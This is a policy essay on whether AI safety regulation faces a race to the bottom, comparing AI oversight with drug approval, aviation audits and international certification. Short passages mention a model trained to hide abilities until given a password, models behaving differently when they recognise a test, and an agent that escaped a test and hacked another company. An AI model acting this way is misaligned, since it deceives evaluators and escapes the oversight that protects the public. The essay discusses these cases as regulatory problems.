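States have nevertheless given way. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and the privacy group says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawyer David Stauss says in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) that the administration also helped stop bills in Utah and Florida.

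The pressure on Colorado to retreat came from the federal government and a company, so this doesn't look like a race between states. But the pressure didn't cause all of the retreat. The governor had signed the original law with reservations, and legislators had already postponed it once before Trump's December order.

### A federal rule in place of state rules

In June 2026, US House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

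The draft federal framework would loosen rules in some ways and tighten them in others. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best one yet proposed for frontier models. Federal officials would license the auditors and set minimum standards for audits and safety frameworks, which state officials mostly can't do. But Bullock doubts that the draft gives officials clear power to act when an audit finds a developer's safeguards inadequate.

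Bullock still opposes the draft as written, because courts would probably apply the override to far more than the state laws on frontier models. For example, a state might require chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with children. If a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, a judge might treat the law as a rule on development and strike it down. The draft would also stop states for three years from responding to new dangers. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, divided almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the override.

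In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would spare laws that protect children. In November, after the elections, Trahan went further, proposing that states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. If the federal law required an audit every year and California required one every six months, both laws would apply under Trahan's approach, whereas a complete override would cancel California's. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective if California's audits were more frequent but its auditors less independent.

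Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger bill within months, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. Hashim's early count gave Democrats as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need only four Republicans to end a filibuster. But Trump can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of power, possibly alongside a federal standard.

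### A British bill that stalled

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill after Trump's election. The bill would have required companies to give large models to what is now the AI Security Institute for testing. One source in the governing Labour Party said ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The institute still tests models only when their developers agree.

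This is probably closer to a race than anything the EU did, because the reports mention both American policy and a wish to attract business. But the sources were anonymous, and the government shelved a plan but didn't weaken any existing law. Ministers also wanted good relations with Washington for reasons unrelated to AI, such as trade.

### The argument about China

AI companies and their supporters say safety rules could give a rival the lead. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*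 (2026).

This argument can appeal even to people who care mainly about safety. A national rule slows only the developers it applies to, so it could make everyone less safe. If American companies pause to test their models and Chinese companies don't, the most capable models may eventually come from the less careful developers, and the Chinese government could use them for cyberattacks or weapons.

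In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation doesn't serve it. Abiri says the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, all false.

The first is that a lead will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed may gain only a few months. This is a good argument against expecting permanent dominance, but a few months can matter. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, they had time to fix software flaws before others could find them with similar models. However, the lead was useful there because the company released the model slowly.

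The second assumption is that rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. But environmental rules are an imperfect guide, and the delay depends on what an AI rule requires. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead and release three models a year, each after a two-week audit. If they can train the next model during the audit, their lead falls once, to 24 weeks. If they have to stop all work during each audit, they lose six weeks a year, and a rival with no audits would catch up in a little over four years.

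The third assumption is that winning the race would make a country safer. Abiri argues that without safeguards, AI will soon help hostile states spread disinformation, and will later put biological weapons within reach of small groups. In the longer term, developers may race to build systems that nobody can control. Better models, whether Chinese or American, don't protect Americans from these dangers.

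Abiri's argument implies that a country would gain by keeping its AI safeguards even if its rival had none, so AI rivalry would not be the prisoner's dilemma that people often describe. In that case, the United States wouldn't need a treaty with China before regulating its own developers. The argument seems right for safety frameworks, incident reports and most audits, which take little time and help a government find out what its own developers are doing. It is less convincing for a long pause in training, because the country that paused could lose its lead and its rival could still create the same dangers.

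### Did the early rules deserve trimming?

Some of the rules that governments have delayed or replaced were hard to follow. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes companies' concern that the duties for high-risk AI systems would begin without enough standards or guidance. A start-up selling a hiring tool would have had to show that it had dealt with bias, without knowing how much testing regulators would accept, and might have abandoned the product. Europe's medical device law caused similar problems when it took effect before enough notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, were ready.

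Even supporters of safety rules find fault with the state laws. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock also expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, because the state has little power to set audit standards.

Opponents of the changes can answer that these are reasons to improve a rule. The EU could have kept the original date and promised not to fine companies that made an honest effort, much as South Korea did when its law took effect. Each postponement also rewards companies that didn't prepare and encourages others to wait for the next one. Poor design can't justify the 2025 moratorium either, because it would have cancelled good and bad state laws alike and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing".

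The omnibus is easier to defend as a repair because the EU kept most of the duties and set new dates for them. That defense will be weaker if the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are ready.

### The tightening of 2026

The American government moved towards tighter oversight of AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to Bullock, the administration had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI and trying to override state laws. In June Trump issued an order setting up voluntary testing of new frontier models before release, with the National Security Agency leading the work on cyberattacks. Officials also considered compulsory licences modelled on the FDA's approval of drugs. Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that briefly took Anthropic's Fable model offline. Bullock calls this an improvised licensing system and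 argues that Congress should replace it with a proper law.

Members of Congress from both parties have offered bills. Roll Call reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But no bill had enough support to pass, and Trump called the industry's warnings a "hoax".

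Incidents have changed policy in Europe too. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the omnibus's new ban on fake nudes to the scandal over Grok, an xAI chatbot that users had asked to undress people in photographs. The Commission's proposal contained no such ban, so the scandal helped tighten a law meant to reduce burdens.

Incidents don't explain all of the tightening. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier law in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Voters in both parties also want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

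In 2026, incidents and new capabilities seem to have changed more decisions than competition did, but competition still helps keep the response weak. The American testing scheme is voluntary, and the EU's new ban covers only one kind of misuse. In 1962, the thalidomide disaster revived a stalled drug bill, and the United States had a binding law within a year. No AI incident has yet led Congress to pass a binding law, and the Speaker was still warning about China months after Mythos.

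## How far does the experience with medicines carry over to AI?

The 1962 drug law protected Americans even though many other countries kept laxer rules, because a pill that the FDA refuses mostly harms people in the countries that allow it. The harm from some AI products is also mostly limited to the countries that allow them, but other products can harm people in countries that don't, and for those the experience with medicines is a weaker guide.

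### Who gets hurt

A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants harms people in the countries where employers use it. Germany can protect its applicants by keeping the tool out, whatever Brazil decides, so neither country has to loosen its rules because the other has. That makes a race to the bottom less likely, as it did with medicines. But the AI Now Institute, an American research group, points out that patients take drugs on the advice of doctors who must act in their interest, whereas employers, banks and police forces often use AI on other people. An employer may not mind a biased tool, so buyers put less pressure on developers to meet a strict standard.

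Drug regulators mostly deal with harms that stay with the patient, but a model that helps criminals attack computers can do harm even in countries that have banned it. A gang in one country can use a model from a second country to shut down a hospital in a third. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so no country had allowed it onto the market. A few medicines also do harm across borders. Overuse of antibiotics in one country, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that travellers carry to others.

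A government gains less from a strict safety rule when some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other countries. Suppose three countries each host a developer, and a country that adopts a safety rule loses 4 units but prevents 10 units of harm. If all the harm would have fallen at home, the country gains 6 on balance, whatever the others do. If the harm would have spread evenly over the three, the country's own rule spares it only 3.3, less than the 4 it loses. No country then gains by adopting the rule alone, although each would gain 6 if all three adopted it.

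This makes a race to the bottom more likely, because it removes a good reason to stay strict when companies threaten to leave. It isn't yet a race, since no one is trying to attract business. Revesz made a similar point about smoke that drifts between American states. The effect is weaker for a country that would suffer most of the harm. If one of the three countries stood to suffer 60% of it, its own rule would be worth 6 and cost 4, so it should adopt the rule alone. The United States, with its many valuable targets, may be in that position.

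A large market also has less power over this kind of harm. Suppose ten developers can build a model that can help criminals hack into hospitals, and nine of them add strong safeguards everywhere because they want European customers. Europe could keep out an unsafe drug made by a tenth company, but criminals will use the tenth AI model even if Europe bans it. The other nine developers' safeguards still help if the tenth model is a year behind, since hospitals then have a year to fix their systems. But the Brussels effect works only on companies that want to sell in Europe, which may not include the most careless developer.

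### Control at the border

Customs officers can stop a shipment of pills. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* describes how the FDA uses import alerts to have border officials automatically detain a product if, for example, its factory has failed an inspection. The owner can then try to persuade the FDA that the product complies.

A government can fine a foreign AI developer or have its website blocked, even though customs officers can't check a chatbot's answers at the border as they check medicines. Some people will get round a block with software that hides their location, but banks and hospitals mostly won't. For customers like these, a government can control access to online AI services nearly as well as it controls medicines.

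Downloadable weights are much harder to stop than pills because copying them doesn't take a factory. Copying a 500-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over an hour. Regulators may also check such models less. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the American plan for voluntary reviews would leave these models out. If a country's rules raise costs for its own developers while its citizens download foreign models made under laxer rules, the developers have a good argument for looser rules at home, which makes a race to lower standards more likely.

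### Harm before a sale

The FDA's authority over a drug depends largely on its maker wanting to market it. The AI Now Institute asks what would count as the market for AI. If it includes every company that develops a system for internal use, the retailer Walmart would count as an AI company. If it excludes internal use, a developer could use a powerful model for months without any check.

Drug law applies before a drug is sold, starting with the first trials in people. It doesn't require the FDA's approval for experiments on cells and animals, since a bad compound rarely hurts anyone outside the laboratory. AI development has no similarly clear point at which outsiders are first put at risk. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, lets 2,000 engineers use it from February and releases it in June. A rule that applies only from release would require nothing during those four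 months, even though someone could steal the model or it could break into another company's systems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, rates secret internal use as one of the hardest problems. A developer could copy a model as soon as a supervised training run ends and start using it without telling the regulator. The plan relies partly on employees to report this, much as a Volkswagen employee told American regulators that the company's cars contained devices to cheat emissions tests. The problem has grown since 2024, because leading developers now use their models for much of their own programming.

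A rule on how a developer uses its own AI internally is a process rule, so only the government where the developer works can easily enforce it. That government loses jobs and tax revenue if the developer leaves, but gets only part of the benefit if the rule prevents a disaster abroad. It therefore has more reason to be lenient than a drug regulator. Other countries can make good internal practice a condition of sale, as they do with drug factories, but a company that sells nothing there can ignore that condition.

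### What a test can show

A drug trial usually measures an agreed outcome, such as whether patients are alive after a year. The AI Now Institute observes that developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test in this way. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who traced the spread of American drug rules, and Carson Ezell raise a related objection in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* quotes them as saying that approval belongs to a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". They also warn that regulators may set standards on the assumption that future harms will be no worse than past ones.

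Both drugs and models can have faults too rare for a test to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who give it 10,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

Unlike a pill, an AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. *Certified Safe* cites research showing that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities until someone types a password. A model may also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, and such remarks have become more common since. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every government that relies on the result will make the same mistake.

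Uncertain tests make lax rules easier to defend, as they did with Japan's cell treatments, and so make a race to lower standards more likely. But once the tests have been designed, testing a model is much faster than running a clinical trial, so a strict country gives up less by requiring tests. Some dangers are also easier to measure than others. Testers can directly check whether a model can break into a practice network, for instance, but they can't easily check whether it would resist human control. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the American order of June 2026 lays the groundwork for compulsory reviews by creating a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability.

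### Products that keep changing

After a regulator approves a drug, every later pill should contain the same substance, but an AI developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would have a model retested after significant changes and could order a recall. But a company could still get one model approved and secretly sell a different one.

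Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, studied how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They see a strong case for monitoring AI after release, because new data can change its behaviour and a system that works in one setting may fail in another. But they found that some of these sectors don't monitor products particularly well after approval.

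Rules based on a fixed amount of computation can also become laxer without anyone changing them. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that needs 10^26 operations to train a model today could, four years from now, train an equally capable one with about 1.6 × 10^24, well below even the EU's threshold.

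Constant updates to AI systems probably make a race to lower safety standards somewhat more likely. A government that wants to attract developers can review updates leniently without changing its published standard, and other countries may not notice.

### A few host countries and a military contest

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate most of the industry, much as the three regions that founded the ICH could set testing rules for most new drugs. If the two agree, a race to lower safety standards is less likely, but countries without developers have little influence over either government.

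A host government can also have an AI model switched off worldwide in one evening, while no drug regulator could take a medicine away from every patient in the world that quickly. Anthropic received the American order on its Fable and Mythos models at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was switching them off that night.

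The United States and China are also military rivals, and drug regulators never had to worry that a better heart drug would help another country's army. *Certified Safe* lists the risk of slowing American developers among the most serious problems with its plan. This kind of worry has already delayed one government measure. President Trump planned to sign an order on reviewing frontier models on 21 May 2026, but withdrew it because it might "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

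Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved wanted compulsory reviews, but that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped keep them voluntary and shorten them to 30 days. The order states that nothing in its section on reviews authorises compulsory licences for new models.

Military rivalry makes a race to the bottom more likely for rules that slow developers down. It can make one less likely for security rules, because neither government wants the other to steal its best models. *Certified Safe* recommends that regulators approve a model before training, partly because of the risk of theft. A rival that steals a drug's formula must still build factories and run trials, but one that steals a model's weights is in almost as good a position as if it had trained the model itself.

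### Should governments approve models as they approve drugs?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested companies should release AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. By July the administration had rejected the idea. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, as saying a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress.

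Researchers had worked out much of the argument two years earlier. The plan in *Certified Safe* follows the way American regulators certify new aircraft, with some features of drug approval:

1. Before a very large training run, the developer describes the model and its security measures, and the regulator decides whether training can start.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans tests for each one.
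3. After training, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator checks the results and may repeat some of them.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out where and how the company may use it, then keeps inspecting.

This would cover internal use, at least on paper, because any use that the regulator hasn't authorised would be illegal.

Supporters say that a regulator who can block a sale has far more influence than one who can only impose fines. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they need to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. *Certified Safe* applies this argument to AI, where new models quickly overtake old ones.

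The author also concedes that five of twelve practical problems are "deep", including listing everything that could go wrong and proving that a model meets the resulting requirements. Regulators have more evidence now than in 2024, when no known model had passed 10^26 operations and they had little experience of large-scale harm from AI. Several models have since passed that threshold, and regulators have real failures to study in the agents that escaped from tests.

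Approval also depends on honest evidence. Boeing persuaded the American aviation regulator to waive a requirement for its 737 MAX and hid what it knew about an unsafe system. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Other countries had largely accepted the American approval, so the mistake affected them too.

Opponents argue that delay can do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* describes how long Americans waited for beta blockers, a type of heart drug, and how more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA in 1988 for access to experimental AIDS treatments. Delaying an AI model could do harm too, since a model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who fix them.

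Regulators might also come to favour the industry's interests. The AI Now Institute, though sympathetic to strong regulation, cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. Davies and Smakman warn against also giving safety regulators a duty to promote innovation or competitiveness, because in other sectors this has weakened safety without much benefit to the public. A regulator with that second duty would also be easier to draw into a race with other countries.

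Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects formal approval to bring favouritism and political pressure, but thinks the informal American system may be worse. The FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds. After the Fable episode, nobody outside the government knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. CBS News reported in September that the government still hadn't published the testing framework it had finished in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, 2026).

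Developers disagree about who should decide whether a model can be released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to test frontier models as it tests cars, aircraft and drugs, and to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers can afford approval more easily than new competitors, so Anthropic may also gain commercially. But Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

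The history of medicines is good evidence that companies will run more tests if a regulator can stop a sale, but much weaker evidence that tests of AI models will find the worst dangers. An approval requirement would protect other countries more if the United States or China imposed it than if a country without frontier developers did. The government of a developer's home country can check a model before anyone uses it, whereas an importing country can only refuse to admit it.

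| | Feature | Effect on a race to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Harm to people where a product is in use, as with a hiring tool | Less likely |
| Carries over | Influence of large markets over companies that want to sell there | Less likely |
| Carries over in part | Border control, which works for online services but not for downloaded weights | More likely for weights |
| Carries over in part | Testing, which is quick but may miss the worst dangers | More likely where tests are weak |
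| Carries over in part | Approval of a fixed product, since models keep changing | Somewhat more likely |
| Carries over in part | A few powerful governments setting the rules | Less likely if the United States and China agree |
| Does not carry over | Protection from a dangerous product by keeping it out | More likely |
| Does not carry over | Little danger to outsiders before trials or sale | More likely |
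| Does not carry over | Regulation without military rivalry | More likely, except for security rules |

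## What could stop lax jurisdictions from undercutting the rest?

Banning a dangerous foreign AI model doesn't always protect a country, so the country may need the developer's own government to supervise the developer. But that government may worry more about losing business. In the two-government game, a penalty for the lax country could keep both strict. Several proposals for AI try to create a penalty that many governments would be willing to apply.

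### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would judge governments and leave most of the supervision of developers to them. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for supervising AI that could threaten public safety. Military AI is left for separate agreements.
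2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation audits each government's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the governments that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones and stop selling them chips and other inputs.

The standards might require a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 in about 29 days. A developer could therefore train such a model in a data centre just too small to need a licence, and the regulator would need another way to detect the training.

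The trade restrictions would make following rules about how a product is made a condition of selling it, as drug regulators do with foreign factories. But sanctions also harm the countries that impose them, so each government would rather let others do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. They accept that this could backfire, because if one large market left the scheme, others might follow or drop the requirement.

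National regulators would inspect the leading developers, partly because an international inspector who examined a frontier model closely might learn how to build one. Countries with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

### How well this worked for airlines and banks

The proposal draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits national aviation authorities and publishes the results. ICAO can't ban an airline, but the American aviation regulator, the FAA, can restrict airlines based in countries whose oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists the grounds for failing a country, such as inadequate laws or too few trained inspectors.

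In 2015 ICAO published a warning about Thailand's aviation safety oversight, and the FAA then downgraded the country. Thai airlines could no longer start or expand services to the United States, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thailand made every airline that flew abroad apply for a new certificate, and British experts helped its regulator. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017). By then the auditors' list of problems had shrunk only from 572 to 463, the Thai regulator CAAT reports, and the FAA didn't restore the top rating until April 2025.

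So outside pressure made a government change how it supervised airlines, though a full recovery took nearly ten years. The evidence from all countries combined is weaker. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training probably explain much of the drop. After decades of audits, the average score for national oversight was only 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

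The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, relies on a similar threat. It reviews each country against 40 recommendations and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, which should make banks wary of them. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

Researchers disagree about why governments respond to blacklists. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that this led many more governments to outlaw terrorist financing. Later statistical work with more complete data on the lists found no link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks can buy detailed reports on individual clients, so they may learn little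 from a list of countries. Governments still changed their laws, apparently because they expected a listing to hurt them.

If that is right, a threat can work without doing much damage. But a government that mainly wants to get off a list may pass the law and then barely enforce it. An AI certifier would therefore need to check enforcement, for example how many models regulators have examined and whether they have ever ordered a developer to change one.

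Restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, whereas anyone can download a model's weights. Trager and colleagues want the import rules to cover products made with the help of AI, which could now mean almost everything. Customs officers inspecting a shipment of shirts, for example, couldn't tell whether the factory's stock system runs on code written by an uncertified model.

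### Who could apply the pressure?

Trade restrictions work only if enough large markets take part. Suppose a country's AI developers earn $10 billion a year abroad, and meeting the common standards would cost them $1 billion. If certified countries provide 5% of those earnings, staying out costs $500 million, so the country stays out. If they provide 30%, staying out costs $3 billion and the country does better by joining.

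A group without the United States would have little power over the country that matters most. To put pressure on it, members would have to ban the American models that their own hospitals, banks and programmers use, and the ban might hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. Certification looks better suited to stopping a small country from becoming a haven for careless developers after the United States and China have agreed on the rules.

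Legal challenges would be another obstacle. World trade rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or national security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues think these exceptions would cover their plan, but say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how a product was made. However, they also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties were much more likely to work if they had a trade component.

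Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines essential to making them. A handful of governments could therefore deny advanced chips to a lax country. They would have to act together, as members of existing export-control groups do when they agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell.

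Pressure through chip controls has limits too. Chinese developers got round American controls by renting chips in South-East Asia, so the rules would have to cover renting as well as sales. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so chip controls do little about models people have already downloaded. A country that can't buy chips also has a strong reason to learn to make them.

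A threat to withhold chips also works only if countries can get them by meeting safety standards. The United States restricts chip sales to China because China is a military rival, and Trager and colleagues expect that certification alone would not entitle a country to chips. If China adopted every safety standard and still couldn't buy chips, the controls would give it no reason to comply.

### A technical body like the one for medicines

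Regulators could instead copy the ICH, the body that writes common guidelines for testing medicines. A similar body for AI could settle details that change test results, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. A developer could then run one set of tests for several governments.

Choosing members for an AI equivalent of the ICH would be difficult. Each of the ICH's founding regulators could keep a drug off the market, and few AI authorities have comparable power. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, and China's internet regulator can hold up the launch of a public service. The United States, though, has no federal regulator with general authority over AI models, and the states that regulate frontier developers can't sign treaties. National AI institutes have learned a lot about testing from joint exercises, but the British and American ones still depend largely on developers'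 consent. An AI body would probably need institutes to write the tests and regulators to adopt them.

An AI body would also need help from the developers, who employ many of the people who understand these models. In the ICH's early years, the drug industry had half the votes. An AI body could instead let companies comment but not vote, and pay for its work with public money. Or it could follow the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic chambers equal voting power in its highest body, so businesses can't outvote everyone else. Companies also shouldn't control the choice of test cases, as drug companies largely did when they evaluated the new mouse test for cancer.

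Common guidelines would do little to stop undercutting unless governments had to adopt them, as ICH members promise to do. Without a similar promise, a government with no law on AI testing could join an AI body, vote for every guideline and require nothing of its developers. The guidelines would still save companies money where testing is compulsory, and make it easier for other countries to require it later. So a technical body would do more to reduce fragmentation than to prevent a race to the bottom.

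*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring developers of models above a computing threshold to have their models, security and management audited. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments would give up more control than they did in the ICH, where each regulator kept the final decision on every drug.

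### Proposals in late 2026

In early December 2026, the main diplomatic plans were still proposals. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for countries to agree on:

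- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British announcement doesn't say whether the compact would be legally binding, and mentions no penalties or audits of governments. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details may show, for example, what a government would have to do to satisfy the third guardrail, and whether the developer could choose its own experts.

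Britain doesn't yet require all of this itself. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but other governments could use the same argument, and then nobody would go first. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the government was presenting Britain as an "honest broker", but Britain might be more persuasive if it already had a working law on independent checks.

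Canada wants to create a Technology Stability Board. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported in September that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed the idea with counterparts abroad. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the world needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. That board monitors risks to the financial system and agrees on policies, but its decisions don't legally bind its members. A technology board on the same model could warn governments about a lax country but couldn't order it to change.

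The EU has also renewed its push for a global pact. It already has a binding AI law, so it would probably have less to change than most jurisdictions. In Drezner's terms, its adjustment costs would be low.

The United States is the largest obstacle. In September, Canada and 19 other countries used the UN General Assembly to call for stronger oversight of AI, while the American government rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The new Congress may want stricter rules at home, but the president negotiates with other countries, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

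China has been more willing to support international statements. In 2025 it signed the Paris text, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, and that July it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Chinese plan emphasized sharing technology with developing countries. Certification would require China to let foreigners judge how well its regulators supervise its developers, which is much harder than agreeing to cooperate.

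### What common rules could get wrong

A mistake in a common rule affects everyone who adopts it, as happened when New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. Each state can amend its own law, but changing a treaty between 50 countries could take years. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns that a central institution may be slow and brittle. Trager and colleagues propose that a technical body regularly revise the standards, which would reduce the delay but give that body a lot of power.

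Licences could also favour large companies. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of a developer's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 25% if it were $20 million. A high computing threshold would exempt most small developers at first, but more of them would cross it as computing became cheaper, unless someone kept raising it. Two of the twelve people who wrote the certification proposal worked for Microsoft, which could easily afford a licence.

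Poorer countries could lose access to AI because they lack inspectors, even if no dangerous developer works there. ICAO's audits still find shortages of qualified staff in many countries. The offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf would help, if rich countries paid for it. Poorer countries might also have little influence over the standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest similar seats for the leading AI countries, which might otherwise refuse to join. Their proposal also includes seats for other countries, but the leading ones could still dominate.

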